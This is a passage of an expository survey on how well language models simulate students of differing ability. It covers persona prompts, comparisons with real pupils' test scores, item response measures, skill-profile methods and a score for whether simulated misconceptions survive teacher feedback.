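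Hard tests similarly obscure differences between the lowest levels. GPQA Diamond offers four answers per question, and skilled people from other fields score only 34% even with free use of the web. A real layperson, child and toddler would all score close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the order of those three roles on this test means little. It matters more whether the model's score falls to about 25%, and a statistically significant drop from its usual score can still leave it far above that.

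No published test appears to put the same questions to one model at every level from young child through school and university to expert. Two studies come close. Luz de Araujo and colleagues test levels of education from none to graduate, and experts on the same tasks, but they include no child roles and rank the experts separately from the education levels. Basil and colleagues test toddler, child, layperson and expert roles, but no school or university levels. The two sets of results can't simply be combined, because the models, the wording and most of the questions differ. A test of the whole range would need questions from single-digit addition to graduate physics, with enough at each difficulty to distinguish each level from the next.

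## How simulated pupils compare with real ones on the same test

Level ordering compares simulated pupils only with each other. To check whether any of them performs like a real child, researchers need real pupils' answers to the same questions. A simulated class should have the same average as the real class, have a similar spread of scores, and do badly on the same questions. It can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. For example, if every simulated pupil scores 69%, the average may be right, but none scores 40% or 95%, as some real children do.

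### A reading test in Norwegian schools

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, collected 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, aged 8 to 11. The test had 750 questions on 156 texts. Pupils chose between two texts at a time and finished about seven texts in a 45-minute session. Most questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, and in 44 questions pupils had to tick every correct box and no others.

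The researchers split the 80 classes into two halves. The 1,198 pupils in one half were the standard of comparison. Comparing them with the 1,161 in the other half showed how much two groups of real children differ, which is about the smallest difference a simulation could be expected to achieve.

Six language models then took the test in place of the 1,198 pupils, answering the same questions that each pupil had answered. The persona prompt described a typical 5th-grade student in Norway, aged 10 or 11, who might not always answer correctly.

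Balog and Bakken used Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the distributions of scores. It is the average of how far each distribution departs from an equal mixture of the two. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If half of a real class scored 60% and half 80%, while every simulated pupil scored 80%, the divergence would be 0.31.

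They also calculated an item-difficulty correlation, which does not compare individual pupils. They found the shares of real and simulated pupils who answered each question correctly, then correlated the two sets of shares across questions. A correlation of 1 means the shares rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Group | Average score | Divergence from real pupils | Item-difficulty correlation |
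|---|---|---|---|
| Real pupils, comparison half | 68.7% | – | – |
| Real pupils, other half | 66.1% | 0.006 | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95.6% | 0.634 | 0.326 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 0.646 | 0.315 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6% | 0.679 | 0.241 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 | 0.290 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 | 0.255 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 | 0.246 |

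All six models scored above 95%, and the higher a model's average, the further its scores diverged from those of real pupils. Writing the prompt in Norwegian made almost no difference, with Llama's average falling from 96.6% to 96.3%.

Random guessing matched real pupils better than any model did on both divergence and question difficulty. Each pupil answered about 30 questions, so guessers' scores vary a good deal by luck and overlap with those of weaker readers, while the models' scores cluster near 100%. Guessers are right half the time on true-or-false questions but seldom on questions with several boxes to tick, which real pupils also found much the hardest. This probably explains the correlation of 0.409 between guessers and real pupils on question difficulty. On average score, guessing was slightly further from the real pupils than any of the models.

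Divergence can be high because the average score is wrong or because the spread of scores is wrong. For two of the models, the researchers changed randomly chosen correct answers to wrong ones until the average matched the real pupils' average. Divergence fell to about 0.10, so most of it had come from the average, but the rank correlation for question difficulty was below 0.1. Divergence also depends on how many questions each pupil answers. On the 82 questions that required inference or judgement, Llama's average was about as far off as on the rest of the test, but its divergence was 0.28 instead of 0.64. Each pupil answered only a few of these questions, so full marks were probably common among real children as well.

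The prompt made a realistic spread of scores unlikely, because it described the same typical child 1,198 times, with nothing to distinguish a weak reader from a strong one. But a typical child would still score about 69%, so the models' failure to match that average is more serious. It led Balog and Bakken to build a simulator with a limited memory for the text.

### Pupils and models on one scale

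Percentages are hard to compare between tests, since 70% on a grade 4 test and 70% on a grade 12 test require different abilities. The item response formula avoids this problem by treating ability and difficulty separately and using only the gap between them to calculate the chance of a correct answer. For example, a pupil whose ability is two units above a question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly.

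*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) used this formula to place 11 language models among American pupils. It took 249 mathematics and 240 reading questions from NAEP tests for grades 4, 8 and 12. NAEP publishes the share of pupils who chose each answer. For example, 72.2% of pupils correctly chose 40 when a grade 8 question asked how much 217 would increase if its digit 1 became a 5.

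If the average pupil has an ability of 0, the share of correct answers gives the approximate difficulty of a question:

difficulty = log((1 − share correct) / share correct)

The question about 217 has a difficulty of log(0.278 / 0.722), or −0.95, which is fairly easy for grade 8. The researchers then found the ability that best explained each model's right and wrong answers and converted it to a percentile, assuming that pupils' abilities follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average pupil is at the 50th percentile, and an ability of 2 is at about the 98th.

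Each model answered once without a role and then under three prompts that named the grade. The shortest prompt was an instruction to act as an average pupil in that grade. The second longest was to consider what such a pupil would choose and why. The longest was to judge first whether the pupil would get the question right and, if not, to choose the most plausible wrong answer.

The table gives percentiles for four of the models, first without a role and then with a grade prompt. The researchers used whichever grade prompt brought a model closest to the 50th percentile in each subject.

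| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | o3-mini | LearnLM-1.5-Pro | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 99.6 → 18.5 | 98.9 → 98.3 | 99.8 → 75.3 | 63.7 → 58.9 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 99.3 → 22.5 | 98.5 → 99.5 | 99.7 → 93.6 | 43.5 → 49.0 |
| Mathematics, grade 12 | 96.1 → 30.3 | 95.1 → 99.3 | 98.9 → 98.4 | 63.7 → 57.8 |
| Reading, grade 4 | 98.2 → 5.2 | 99.3 → 99.9 | 99.9 → 24.5 | 94.3 → 67.9 |
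| Reading, grade 8 | 98.2 → 7.8 | 99.1 → 98.2 | 94.9 → 53.3 | 84.8 → 69.1 |
| Reading, grade 12 | 77.9 → 30.2 | 86.7 → 86.8 | 65.1 → 58.7 | 83.9 → 55.5 |

Prompts to answer as a pupil in a given grade barely affected o3-mini, a reasoning model, but made Qwen2.5-7B far too weak. On grade 4 reading, Qwen fell from the 98th percentile to the 5th, about the level of random guessing. LearnLM, which Google tuned for teaching, came close to the average grade 8 pupil in reading but stayed far above the average in mathematics.

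No pairing of model and prompt matched the average pupil across all grades and both subjects. Mistral-7B came closest, within 20 points of the 50th percentile on every test, but it needed a different prompt for each subject. In mathematics it scored near the average even when it wasn't asked to play a pupil, because it is a weak model.

Choosing the best prompt for each model also makes grade prompts look more reliable than they are. Giving all 11 models the longest prompt reduced their average distance from the 50th percentile on grade 4 reading from 41.9 points to 28.2, but increased it on grade 8 mathematics from 35.0 points to 38.2.

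Some models matched real pupils' scores by accident. Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, scored at the 43rd percentile on grade 12 reading without being asked to play a role. It scored like a slightly below-average pupil because it reads poorly, but that doesn't mean it makes the same mistakes as a pupil. Ekaterina Kochmar, one of the researchers, told Sparks that simulated students "fail in different ways than humans" (*How AI Simulations Match Up to Real Students*, 2025).

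Srivatsa and colleagues propose that a usable stand-in should be within one unit of the average pupil's ability. This is loose, since it admits anything from the 16th percentile to the 84th. (The paper gives the 7th to the 93rd, but those percentiles correspond to 1.5 units.) The researchers also want ability to rise with grade, but their percentiles can't test this because each one compares a model with pupils of one grade on that grade's questions. A perfect simulator of average pupils would be at the 50th percentile in every grade.

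### How widely the answers spread

A language model's single answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't show how close it came to choosing another. Before answering, the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, including the letters A to D. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) treated these probabilities as the shares of an imaginary class of pupils choosing each answer. If a model gives A a probability of 70%, then 70% of the class chooses A.

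Researchers compared 18 open models with real test-takers on 549 NAEP questions in reading, US history and economics, and on 504 Cambridge reading questions for learners of English. They wanted to know whether ordinary training had already produced human-like answers, so they did not ask the models to play pupils. They asked each model every question four times, with the options in different positions, because their order affects a model's choice.

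Large models gave nearly all the probability to a single option. To correct this, the researchers applied temperature scaling, which flattens a set of probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right answer 97% and each of three wrong answers 1%. A temperature of 3 changes these to about 60% and 13%. The share of correct answers is now believable, but the wrong answers are still equally popular, as they rarely are among real pupils. On the question about 217, 11.7% of pupils chose 4, the difference between the digits if their place is ignored, and only 3.5% chose 400.

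Säuberli and colleagues found that this weakness mattered in practice. They compared the scaled models with a simple rule that gives the right answer the same probability on every question and divides the rest equally among the wrong ones. Only a few very large models clearly beat the rule, and only on the easiest Cambridge questions. The study's best results were also on those questions, where the models' probabilities for the right answer correlated at 0.32 to 0.56 with the share of people who got it right. On some grade 4 history questions the correlation was negative, so the models tended to give the right answer a higher probability where pupils did worse. These results are a best case because the researchers chose the temperatures using the same human answers they tested the models against.

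The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, so a developer who fills a simulated class with several models may get less variety than expected.

Zhou and colleagues found that models' answer sheets varied too little compared with those of real pupils. Before trying skill-by-skill profiles, they asked models to predict a typical test-taker's answers to 15 fraction problems, and repeated this 536 times to match the number of real middle-school pupils. The pupils produced 267 different patterns of right and wrong answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced five, and 64% of its answer sheets were entirely correct.

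In seven of the eight set-ups, the standard deviation of the simulated pupils' ability was below 0.45, compared with 1.00 for the real pupils. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.96, but a spread this close to that of the real pupils can come from a handful of answer sheets repeated hundreds of times.

### Ranking questions without matching pupils

The same simulation with Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the 15 fraction problems by difficulty rather well, with a rank correlation of 0.82 with the real pupils' order, but it overstated the share of correct answers by an average of 23 percentage points.

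Acquaye and colleagues got still better results with simulated classrooms, in which ten open models each played 300 pupils on 631 NAEP mathematics questions. For individual models, the simulated share of correct answers correlated with the real share at 0.42 to 0.78, depending on the model and grade. Averaging three Gemma models raised the correlation to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. The researchers chose those three because they had done best on these same questions, so the correlations would probably be somewhat lower on new questions. When the researchers asked models directly what share of pupils would answer correctly, without role-play, the correlations were close to zero.

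These results are compatible with the failures in Norway and in the NAEP percentiles, because correlation is high whenever a class makes more mistakes on harder questions, regardless of how many mistakes it makes in total or who makes them. Suppose 80%, 60% and 40% of real pupils answer three questions correctly. In a simulated class of 100, the 25 weakest pupils solve only the easiest question, the next 35 solve the two easier ones, and the other 40 solve all three. The simulated shares are therefore 100%, 75% and 40%, which correlate with the real shares at 0.995. Yet the simulated class produces only three different sets of answers, and nobody in it misses an easy question by accident or gets a hard one right by luck.

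Adding simulated pupils to a class can also improve the ranking without making any of them more realistic, because random errors average out. For Gemma-2-9B, the grade 4 correlation rose from 0.62 with 50 pupils to 0.69 with 300. Giving the class of 50 varied first names raised its correlation to 0.72, but Acquaye and colleagues could not establish why.

Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 ranked questions with a correlation of 0.87 but typically misjudged their difficulty by 1.90 on a scale from −2 to 2. An examiner can use this ranking to sort draft questions from easy to hard, but it isn't enough for setting a pass mark. Under the item response formula, an average pupil has a 50% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly. If the simulation underestimates that question's difficulty by 1.90, the predicted chance is 87%.

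Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models that are worse at mathematics often simulate classes better. Gemma-2-27B, which solved 74% of the questions itself, reached a correlation of 0.78 in grade 12, while Qwen2.5-32B, which solved 93%, reached 0.51. But the pattern reverses within the Gemma 3 family. Gemma-3-4B, the weakest solver of all at 56%, had lower correlations in every grade than Gemma-3-27B, which solved 83%. Llama-3-8B solved 81% and had the lowest correlations of the ten models. Being worse at mathematics doesn't by itself explain why the Gemma models did well.

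The useful variety in a simulated group may also come from something other than the roles. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied discrimination, which is how well a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. They had 42 models answer 793 Cambridge reading questions with no role and as a lower-, medium- and higher-proficiency test-taker. Accuracy rose from the lower to the medium to the higher role in only eight models, and chance alone would produce about seven. On average, accuracy was 0.56 percentage points higher in the higher role than in the lower one.

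The researchers then treated each combination of model and role as a separate test-taker. For every question, they calculated how strongly success on it correlated with success on the other questions at the same language level. Their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.231 with the values from real test-takers. The 42 models with no role reached 0.210, while the four versions of a single model averaged −0.006. Nearly all of the signal therefore came from differences between models rather than from the levels they were playing. However, Chen and colleagues gave the models only a label for each level. Acquaye and colleagues described each level more fully in their simulated classrooms, where accuracy did rise from Below Basic to Advanced.

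Using different models as the pupils does not guarantee a good ranking either. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier attempt with questions from a database course, where the estimated difficulties had a correlation of only 0.348 with the real ones. The classroom method of Acquaye and colleagues also did less well on questions from outside NAEP. On 150 British school mathematics questions from the Eedi learning platform, Gemma-2-9B reached a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.61 to 0.74 on the American NAEP questions.

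Even on the NAEP questions, the simulated classes were poor at predicting which mistakes real pupils would make. Simulated and real pupils had the same most common wrong answer on roughly 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. Picking at random from the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Acquaye and colleagues instead put chance at 25%, and call the results modestly above it.

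## Whether the learner fails where its profile says it should

A learner with partial mastery has only some of the skills a test requires, and a total score doesn't show which. Suppose a test has ten subtractions that need borrowing and ten multiplications. One pupil uses Raphael's subtraction rule but knows the times tables, so he gets every subtraction wrong. Another pupil can borrow but never learned the tables, so she gets every multiplication wrong. Both score 50%, though they need different lessons.

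To check whether a simulator can distinguish the skills a learner has from the skills it lacks, a researcher has to decide in advance which skills the simulated learner has, label each question with the skills it needs, and compare accuracy skill by skill.

Lu and Wang (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Generative Students*. They used GPT-4 to simulate 45 students answering 20 multiple-choice questions on heuristic evaluation, a way of checking software interfaces against ten design rules. Each profile gave example answers to show which rules the student had mastered and which pairs the student confused. Rules left out of the profile counted as unknown.

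Students with five mastered rules and one confused pair mostly failed where their profiles implied they should. They got 85.2% of questions right when the answer was a mastered rule and no confused rule was among the other options. They got only 11.0% right when the answer was one of the confused pair and its partner was also an option. But they got 52.1% right, about twice the rate expected from guessing, when the answer was an unknown rule and no confused rule was among the other options. Some of these students could have ruled out options they knew were wrong, but leaving a rule out of the profile clearly didn't make the model answer as if the student didn't know it.

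Lu and Wang got these results by asking GPT-4 to play a teacher predicting the student's answer. When they asked it to answer as the student, it followed the profile less well and tended to answer correctly even where the profile described a confusion.

### A profile of ones and zeros

Apartsin and colleagues built a benchmark for partial mastery in school mathematics. They converted problems tagged to the US Common Core curriculum into multiple-choice questions with four options. Their detailed tests use 100 questions each for grades 4 and 5. The grade 4 questions cover four skills: measurement and data, whole-number operations, fractions, and algebraic thinking. The grade 5 questions cover all but measurement and data. Since each skill is either retained or missing, there are 16 possible profiles in grade 4 and 8 in grade 5, and the researchers tested all of them.

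Every prompt lists the student's retained and missing skills. One version adds instructions to answer correctly on the retained skills and to make consistent mistakes on the missing ones. Another replaces the instructions with examples of right and wrong answers to questions that aren't on the test. A hybrid version includes both the instructions and the examples.

The researchers measured how closely a model followed its profile with the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

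RMSE = √( [(k₁ − a₁)² + (k₂ − a₂)² + …] / K )

Here K is the number of skills, each k is the 1 or 0 in the profile, and each a is the share of that skill's questions the model answered correctly. An RMSE of 0 means the model got everything right on retained skills and everything wrong on missing ones. The table applies the formula to five invented learners whose profile includes multiplication but not borrowing:

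| Simulated learner | Borrowing | Multiplication | Total | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the profile | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Has the opposite gap | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Makes random errors | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Ignores the profile | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.71 |
| Guesses at borrowing (four options) | 25% | 100% | 62.5% | 0.18 |

The hybrid prompt, which combined instructions and examples, reached an RMSE of 0.08 in grade 4 and 0.12 in grade 5. With instructions alone or examples alone, the RMSE was between 0.46 and 0.59. That is not much better than ignoring the profile, since a model that answered everything correctly would average an RMSE of about 0.67 across the 16 grade 4 profiles.

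Some of the detailed results are worse than these hybrid averages. Even Claude, the model that followed its profiles most closely, scored 85% and 79% on the two skills it should have retained in one grade 4 profile, which puts the RMSE for that profile at 0.13 or higher.

The researchers also measured damage to retained skills. Relative loss is the drop in accuracy on a skill divided by the model's accuracy on that skill when the profile includes every skill. For example, a fall from 95% to 76% is a loss of 0.2. The loss should be close to 1 for a missing skill and close to 0 for a retained one.

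Claude best separated missing skills from retained ones. Its accuracy on missing skills fell to 7.6% of its full-mastery level in grade 4 and 16.2% in grade 5, while accuracy on retained skills stayed near that level. DeepSeek and GPT-4o separated the two less sharply, and the difference varied by skill. When fractions were missing from the profile, GPT-4o still answered 38% of the grade 4 fraction questions correctly, while Claude answered none correctly. Apartsin and colleagues report model families rather than exact versions, so these rankings may not apply to current models.

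The researchers also estimated how well each model should do on retained skills, given how its scores on different skills varied together. In grade 4, the models came within eight percentage points of the estimate. In grade 5, all three exceeded it by 14 to 20 points. They treat this as a good result, but the estimate is probably too low if every model exceeds it by that much.

Claude scored zero on fractions, but a pupil who can't do fractions and guesses among four options will get about a quarter of the questions right. To miss every question, a model has to avoid the correct answers, which usually means knowing them. A score of zero would suit Raphael, whose rule always gives a wrong answer when borrowing is needed, but the benchmark doesn't specify such a rule and records only whether each answer was right. It also favours a model that avoids correct answers over one that guesses, whose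 RMSE of 0.18 in the table is worse than either hybrid average.

### Predicting pupils' answers to fraction problems

After testing models without profiles, Zhou and colleagues gave the same fraction problems to simulated pupils with skill-by-skill profiles. Their method, Cognitive Diagnostic Profiling, has six steps:

1. Divide the subject into skills. For subtracting fractions, the researchers used five: basic subtraction, simplifying, separating a whole number from a fraction, borrowing from the whole number, and converting a whole number to a fraction.
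2. Mark each skill as mastered or not. Five skills give 2⁵ = 32 profiles.
3. Describe each mark in words. For a pupil without the fourth skill, the prompt says that the pupil can't borrow correctly and makes systematic errors.
4. Decide how many simulated pupils get each profile.
5. Have the model answer all 15 questions for each of 536 simulated pupils, the same number as in the real group.
6. Analyse the answers with the same statistics that testers use for real pupils.

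Like Lu and Wang, the researchers asked the model to play a teacher who predicts what the pupil will write. One of the problems is 4 4/12 − 2 7/12, which equals 1 9/12. A pupil with Raphael's habit of taking the smaller number from the larger would write 2 3/12. The prompt doesn't mention this or any other specific error, so the model has to invent one. They marked answers only as right or wrong, so their results don't show whether the invented errors resemble those of real pupils.

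The researchers tested eight configurations of Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral models under three conditions. The first was the earlier test without profiles. In the second, each simulated pupil had an even chance of having each skill. In the third, the profiles appeared in the proportions the researchers had estimated for the real pupils.

The table shows how well each simulated class reproduced the difficulty of the 15 problems. The first number in each cell is the rank correlation with the real difficulties, and the second is the RMSE on the item response scale. "Thinking" means reasoning mode was on.

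| Configuration | No profile | Random profiles | Real proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Thinking) | 0.66 / 3.96 | 0.83 / 1.40 | 0.89 / 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash (Thinking) | 0.24 / 6.31 | 0.86 / 1.30 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.00 / 6.57 | 0.54 / 1.74 | 0.68 / 2.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (Thinking) | 0.08 / 5.95 | 0.70 / 1.07 | 0.75 / 1.67 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.37 / 3.80 | 0.40 / 2.70 | 0.45 / 1.99 |
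| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.50 / 4.20 | 0.47 / 3.65 | 0.51 / 2.99 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.54 / 4.50 | 0.42 / 4.56 | 0.48 / 3.78 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.40 / 4.46 | 0.74 / 3.38 | 0.73 / 3.50 |

(Gemini 3.1 Pro has 0.66 without profiles here, not the 0.82 given earlier, because this table ranks estimated difficulties and the earlier figure ranked shares of correct answers.)

Gemini 3.0 Flash (Thinking) improved the most. Without profiles, its 536 simulated pupils produced only three patterns of right and wrong answers, and 78% shared one of them. With so little variation, the statistics made the problems look far too easy. With random profiles, the class produced 52 patterns, the rank correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.86, and the error fell from 6.31 to 1.30. With the real proportions, the correlation and the error were both 0.90. An error of that size is still substantial, since it could turn a pupil's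 50% chance of success into a predicted 71%.

The third condition had an unfair advantage because the researchers estimated the proportions from the answers of the same 536 pupils whose results they were trying to reproduce. They describe its results as an upper bound. A developer with a new test would have to estimate the proportions from an earlier group of pupils or from expert judgement. But random profiles, which used no information about the real group, had already produced most of the improvement for Gemini 3.0 Flash (Thinking).

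The method worked much less well for some other models. Random profiles slightly worsened the ranking from both Qwen models. DeepSeek V3.2 (Thinking) had a larger error with the real proportions than with random ones. Its simulated pupils scored on average 2.78 marks out of 15 more than real pupils with the same profiles, and the real proportions increased this excess because they included many pupils with all five skills. Qwen 3.5 27B's simulated pupils scored too low. Even with every skill marked as mastered, they scored only about as well as the average real pupil, because a profile can't supply ability that the model lacks.

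Zhou and colleagues also checked the 32 profiles separately. Because the real pupils' exact skills are unknown, they used a statistical model to estimate the score for each profile. The simulated and expected scores correlated at 0.92 to 0.98, depending on the configuration. But these are total scores, and a simulated pupil who can't borrow could miss the wrong questions and still get the expected total. The better difficulty rankings are indirect evidence that missing skills affected the right questions, because a problem that needs several skills should become harder when pupils lack any of them. The fraction problems have been public for decades, so the models may have seen them in training.

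### Deciding the outcome before the model writes

*From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* presents a method called Stochastic Student Knowledge Graphs. A program separate from the language model uses the student's profile to decide, by chance, whether the student answers correctly. The model then writes an explanation to match.

The researchers used a language model, with human checking, to break an algebra textbook into 864 small pieces of knowledge. Some are definitions, some are steps in a procedure, and some concern which method to use. They then listed the pieces needed to solve each of the 379 SAT algebra questions. A student's profile gives the probability that the student knows each piece.

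In one question, Alan's car travels 25 miles per gallon, gasoline costs $4 per gallon, and Alan wants to spend $5 less each week. Students choose the equation for m, the number of miles to cut. The correct choice is (4/25)m = 5. A student who inverts the rate would choose (25/4)m = 5, and one who misreads the final amount would choose (4/25)m = 95.

The program makes two random draws for each required step. The first decides whether the student knows the step, and the second gives a student who does know it a 5% chance of a careless slip. If p is the probability of knowing a step, the chance of getting it right is therefore

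0.95 × p

The gasoline question needs five such steps from the textbook, plus one that the textbook doesn't state. An average student who knows each step with a probability of 60% has a 57% chance of getting each one right, and so a 6% chance (0.57⁵) of getting all five right. A near-expert who knows each step with a probability of 92% has a 51% chance of getting all five right. One failed step is enough to fail the question, however strong the student is elsewhere. The exception is a forgotten definition, which makes the student sound less certain but doesn't affect the answer.

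For all five profiles, the table compares this method with the teacher prompt, the most effective prompt the researchers tried on Gemini.

| Profile | Chance of knowing each piece | Teacher prompt | Program decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-expert | 85–99% | 100% | 85.2% |
| Average | 50–70% | 89.4% | 57.8% |
| Struggling | 10–30% | 86.5% | 44.1% |
| Weak foundations | 10–25% in early chapters, 60–80% later | 91.2% | 48.5% |
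| Weak advanced topics | 80–95% in early chapters, 15–35% later | 97.6% | 59.9% |

The student who is weak on the foundations knows more of the textbook overall than the student who is weak on advanced topics, but scores lower because most of the questions use early material.

The teacher prompt had worked better for Lu and Wang and for Zhou and colleagues. The researchers point out that their version used a plain table of skills, whereas Lu and Wang's included example answers. Apartsin and colleagues also found that a list of skills worked well only when they also instructed the model to make mistakes and gave it examples of mistakes.

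Four measures compare the methods. The first is accuracy for each profile, shown in the table. The second is the monotonicity score for the near-expert, average and struggling students, on which the program scored 0.98. Neither can detect misplaced errors, so the random-error control, which makes as many errors as the program, nearly matches it on both.

The third measure is the error rate on the student's weak skills minus the error rate on the strong ones. A student who missed every borrowing question and no multiplication questions would score 100 percentage points, and one who made errors at random would score about zero.

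| Method | Weak foundations | Weak advanced topics |
|---|---|---|
| Program decides | 21.7 points | 7.9 points |
| Random errors | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| Teacher prompt | 1.0 points | 3.0 points |

The program clearly placed errors better for the student with weak foundations. The evidence for the other student is weaker, since random errors produced a gap of 6.2 points for one profile by chance. The teacher prompt led to so few errors that it could hardly have produced a large gap.

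The fourth measure tests whether lower mastery of a piece of knowledge goes with more errors on the questions that need it. The correlation between mastery and error rate was −0.46. This confirms that the program works as designed, but it isn't independent evidence of realism, because the program used the same mastery values to create the errors.

The errors are also less specific than the gasoline example suggests. When a simulated student slips on a particular step, the program can choose the wrong answer that slip would produce, but it did so in only 19 of 1,895 simulated answers. It chose nearly all of the roughly 770 wrong answers at random from the incorrect options. It also makes new draws for each question, so the same student can know how to convert units on one question and not on the next. A class of such students may have realistic error rates, but it can't include a student like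 Raphael, who makes the same mistake every time.

The researchers also haven't compared the scores with real students' results. The struggling student's score of 44.1% is surprisingly high, because this student has at most a 28.5% chance of solving a question without guessing if it has at least one step that counts. Lucky guesses and questions that need only definitions presumably explain the difference.

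### Whether this is still role-play

When a program chooses the simulated student's answers, the student's accuracy isn't evidence that the language model can stay in role, because the model plays the student only in the explanation. In all 1,895 cases, the explanation ended with the answer the program had chosen. That is a useful check, but an explanation can reach the chosen wrong answer and still contain reasoning the student shouldn't know.

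*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, lists "profile leakage" among the hazards of simulated students. Leakage occurs when the profile determines the response directly instead of influencing it through realistic characteristics of the learner. Stochastic Student Knowledge Graphs come close to this by design. This may not matter for trying out exam questions if the answers match those of real students. It is a bigger problem when teachers practise with simulated students, because they will ask follow-up questions for which nobody has listed the required steps, and the model will have to generate those answers without a list.

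Some systems let the model determine where the learner fails, but have it write the learner's reply in a separate step. *AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) trains a tutor with simulated students, whose first attempt at a problem has two stages. The model first works through the problem privately, using only the methods in the student's profile and stopping before any step the student can't do. A second call to the model then turns this work into the student's reply, with instructions not to recompute or repair anything. Before any tutoring, these students solved only 4.3% of problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. This is still role-play in the ordinary sense, because in the private stage the model has to hold back methods it could otherwise use.

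The system in *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a real student's past answers and predicts how that student will handle the next question, including any likely error, rather than relying on the model to act the part. Fixed rules turn the prediction into limits on the reply, and the model writes the answer within them. In one problem, a student walks 300 metres at 10 metres per minute and returns at 15. The average speed is 12, but the system predicted that one third-grader would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The real third-grader did get the question wrong. Three simpler prompts, including one with the same summary of the third-grader, all produced the correct answer, 12.

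Predicting how a student would handle each question mattered more than describing the student. On science questions from Brazil's national school exam, real students averaged 39.4% and the full system averaged 38.4%. Without the prediction step, the system's average rose to 80.2%, even though the model still had the student's profile. The researchers argue that prediction uses the model's competence instead of suppressing it, because the model must know the right method to work out where a student will depart from it.

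The system is much better at reproducing how many questions a student misses than which ones. On the third-grade mathematics questions, its answers matched the real pupil's result, right or wrong, 75.2% of the time. Those pupils got 83.1% of the questions right, so predicting a correct answer every time would have matched more often. Placing the correct number of errors at random would have matched about 72% of the time. On the Brazilian exam, the system matched 63.0% of results, compared with 60.6% for predicting a wrong answer every time.

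Jiang and colleagues also compared the content of predicted errors with that of learners' errors in real mathematics tutoring sessions. When one learner expanded 3(n − 4) as 3n − 4, the system predicted the same mistake, while all four role-playing methods gave the correct 3n − 12. In sessions where the tutor was a language model, an LLM judge labelled errors by type of knowledge, stage of the solution and cause. The system reproduced 56.5% of the learners' errors on all three labels, compared with 11.0% for the best role-playing method. But the system also made many errors that the learners didn't make, and its reported scores imply that only about a quarter of its errors matched a real one on all three labels.

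## Whether a misconception survives a teacher's feedback

A wrong answer is weak evidence that a simulated pupil holds a misconception. The developer may have put the answer in the prompt, or the model may have solved the problem correctly and then altered the result. In either case, the model can answer 351 to 325 − 74 without using Raphael's rule of taking the smaller digit from the larger. A teacher's feedback helps distinguish these cases from a real misconception. A pupil who believes in the rule has a reason to change his answer when the teacher explains why it fails, but much less reason when she discusses another mistake or tells him only that he is wrong.

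*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* turns this idea into a test of what Do, Sonkar and Sachan call misconception faithfulness, meaning that a simulated learner keeps its wrong belief until feedback addresses that belief.

### Three comments on one mistake

One of the researchers' illustrations uses Raphael's rule. A pupil works out 182 − 125 and gets 63 instead of 57, because 5 − 2 = 3 and 8 − 2 = 6. The test keeps the problem and the wrong answer the same and changes only the teacher's comment. In the table, the first two comments are illustrative, and the third is the fixed message the researchers used.

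| Feedback | Comment on 182 − 125 = 63 | What a faithful learner does |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: addresses the actual misconception | "You can't swap the digits round when the top one is smaller. Where could you get more ones?" | Corrects the answer to 57 |
| Misaligned: addresses a different misconception on the same topic | "When you borrow, remember to take one off the tens digit." | Keeps 63, or questions the comment |
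| Generic: says only that the answer is wrong | "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?" | Keeps 63, or is unsure |

The misaligned comment sounds like useful teaching, so it detects a model that corrects itself after any detailed advice. The generic comment contains nothing about the method, so if the learner answers 57 after reading it, the method must come from what the learner already knows.

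The first mistake comes from the prompt, which tells the model that it is a student learning maths, gives it the problem and the wrong answer, and says that it believes this answer is correct. The teacher then comments and asks the model what it now thinks the answer is. The prompt never names the misconception, so the model has to infer it from the wrong answer.

### The Selective Flip Score

The researchers call a change to the correct answer a flip. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of replies that flip after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, the Selective Flip Score is

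SFS = F_T − (F_M + F_G) / 2

A learner who always flips after targeted feedback and never otherwise scores 1. A learner who always flips scores 0, and so does one who never flips. Llama 3.3 70B, on a set of arithmetic problems called Malrule, flipped after 91% of targeted, 89% of misaligned and 73% of generic comments:

0.91 − (0.89 + 0.73) / 2 = 0.10

The same score can be written as the sum of two parts:

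SFS = (F_T − F_M) + (F_M − F_G) / 2

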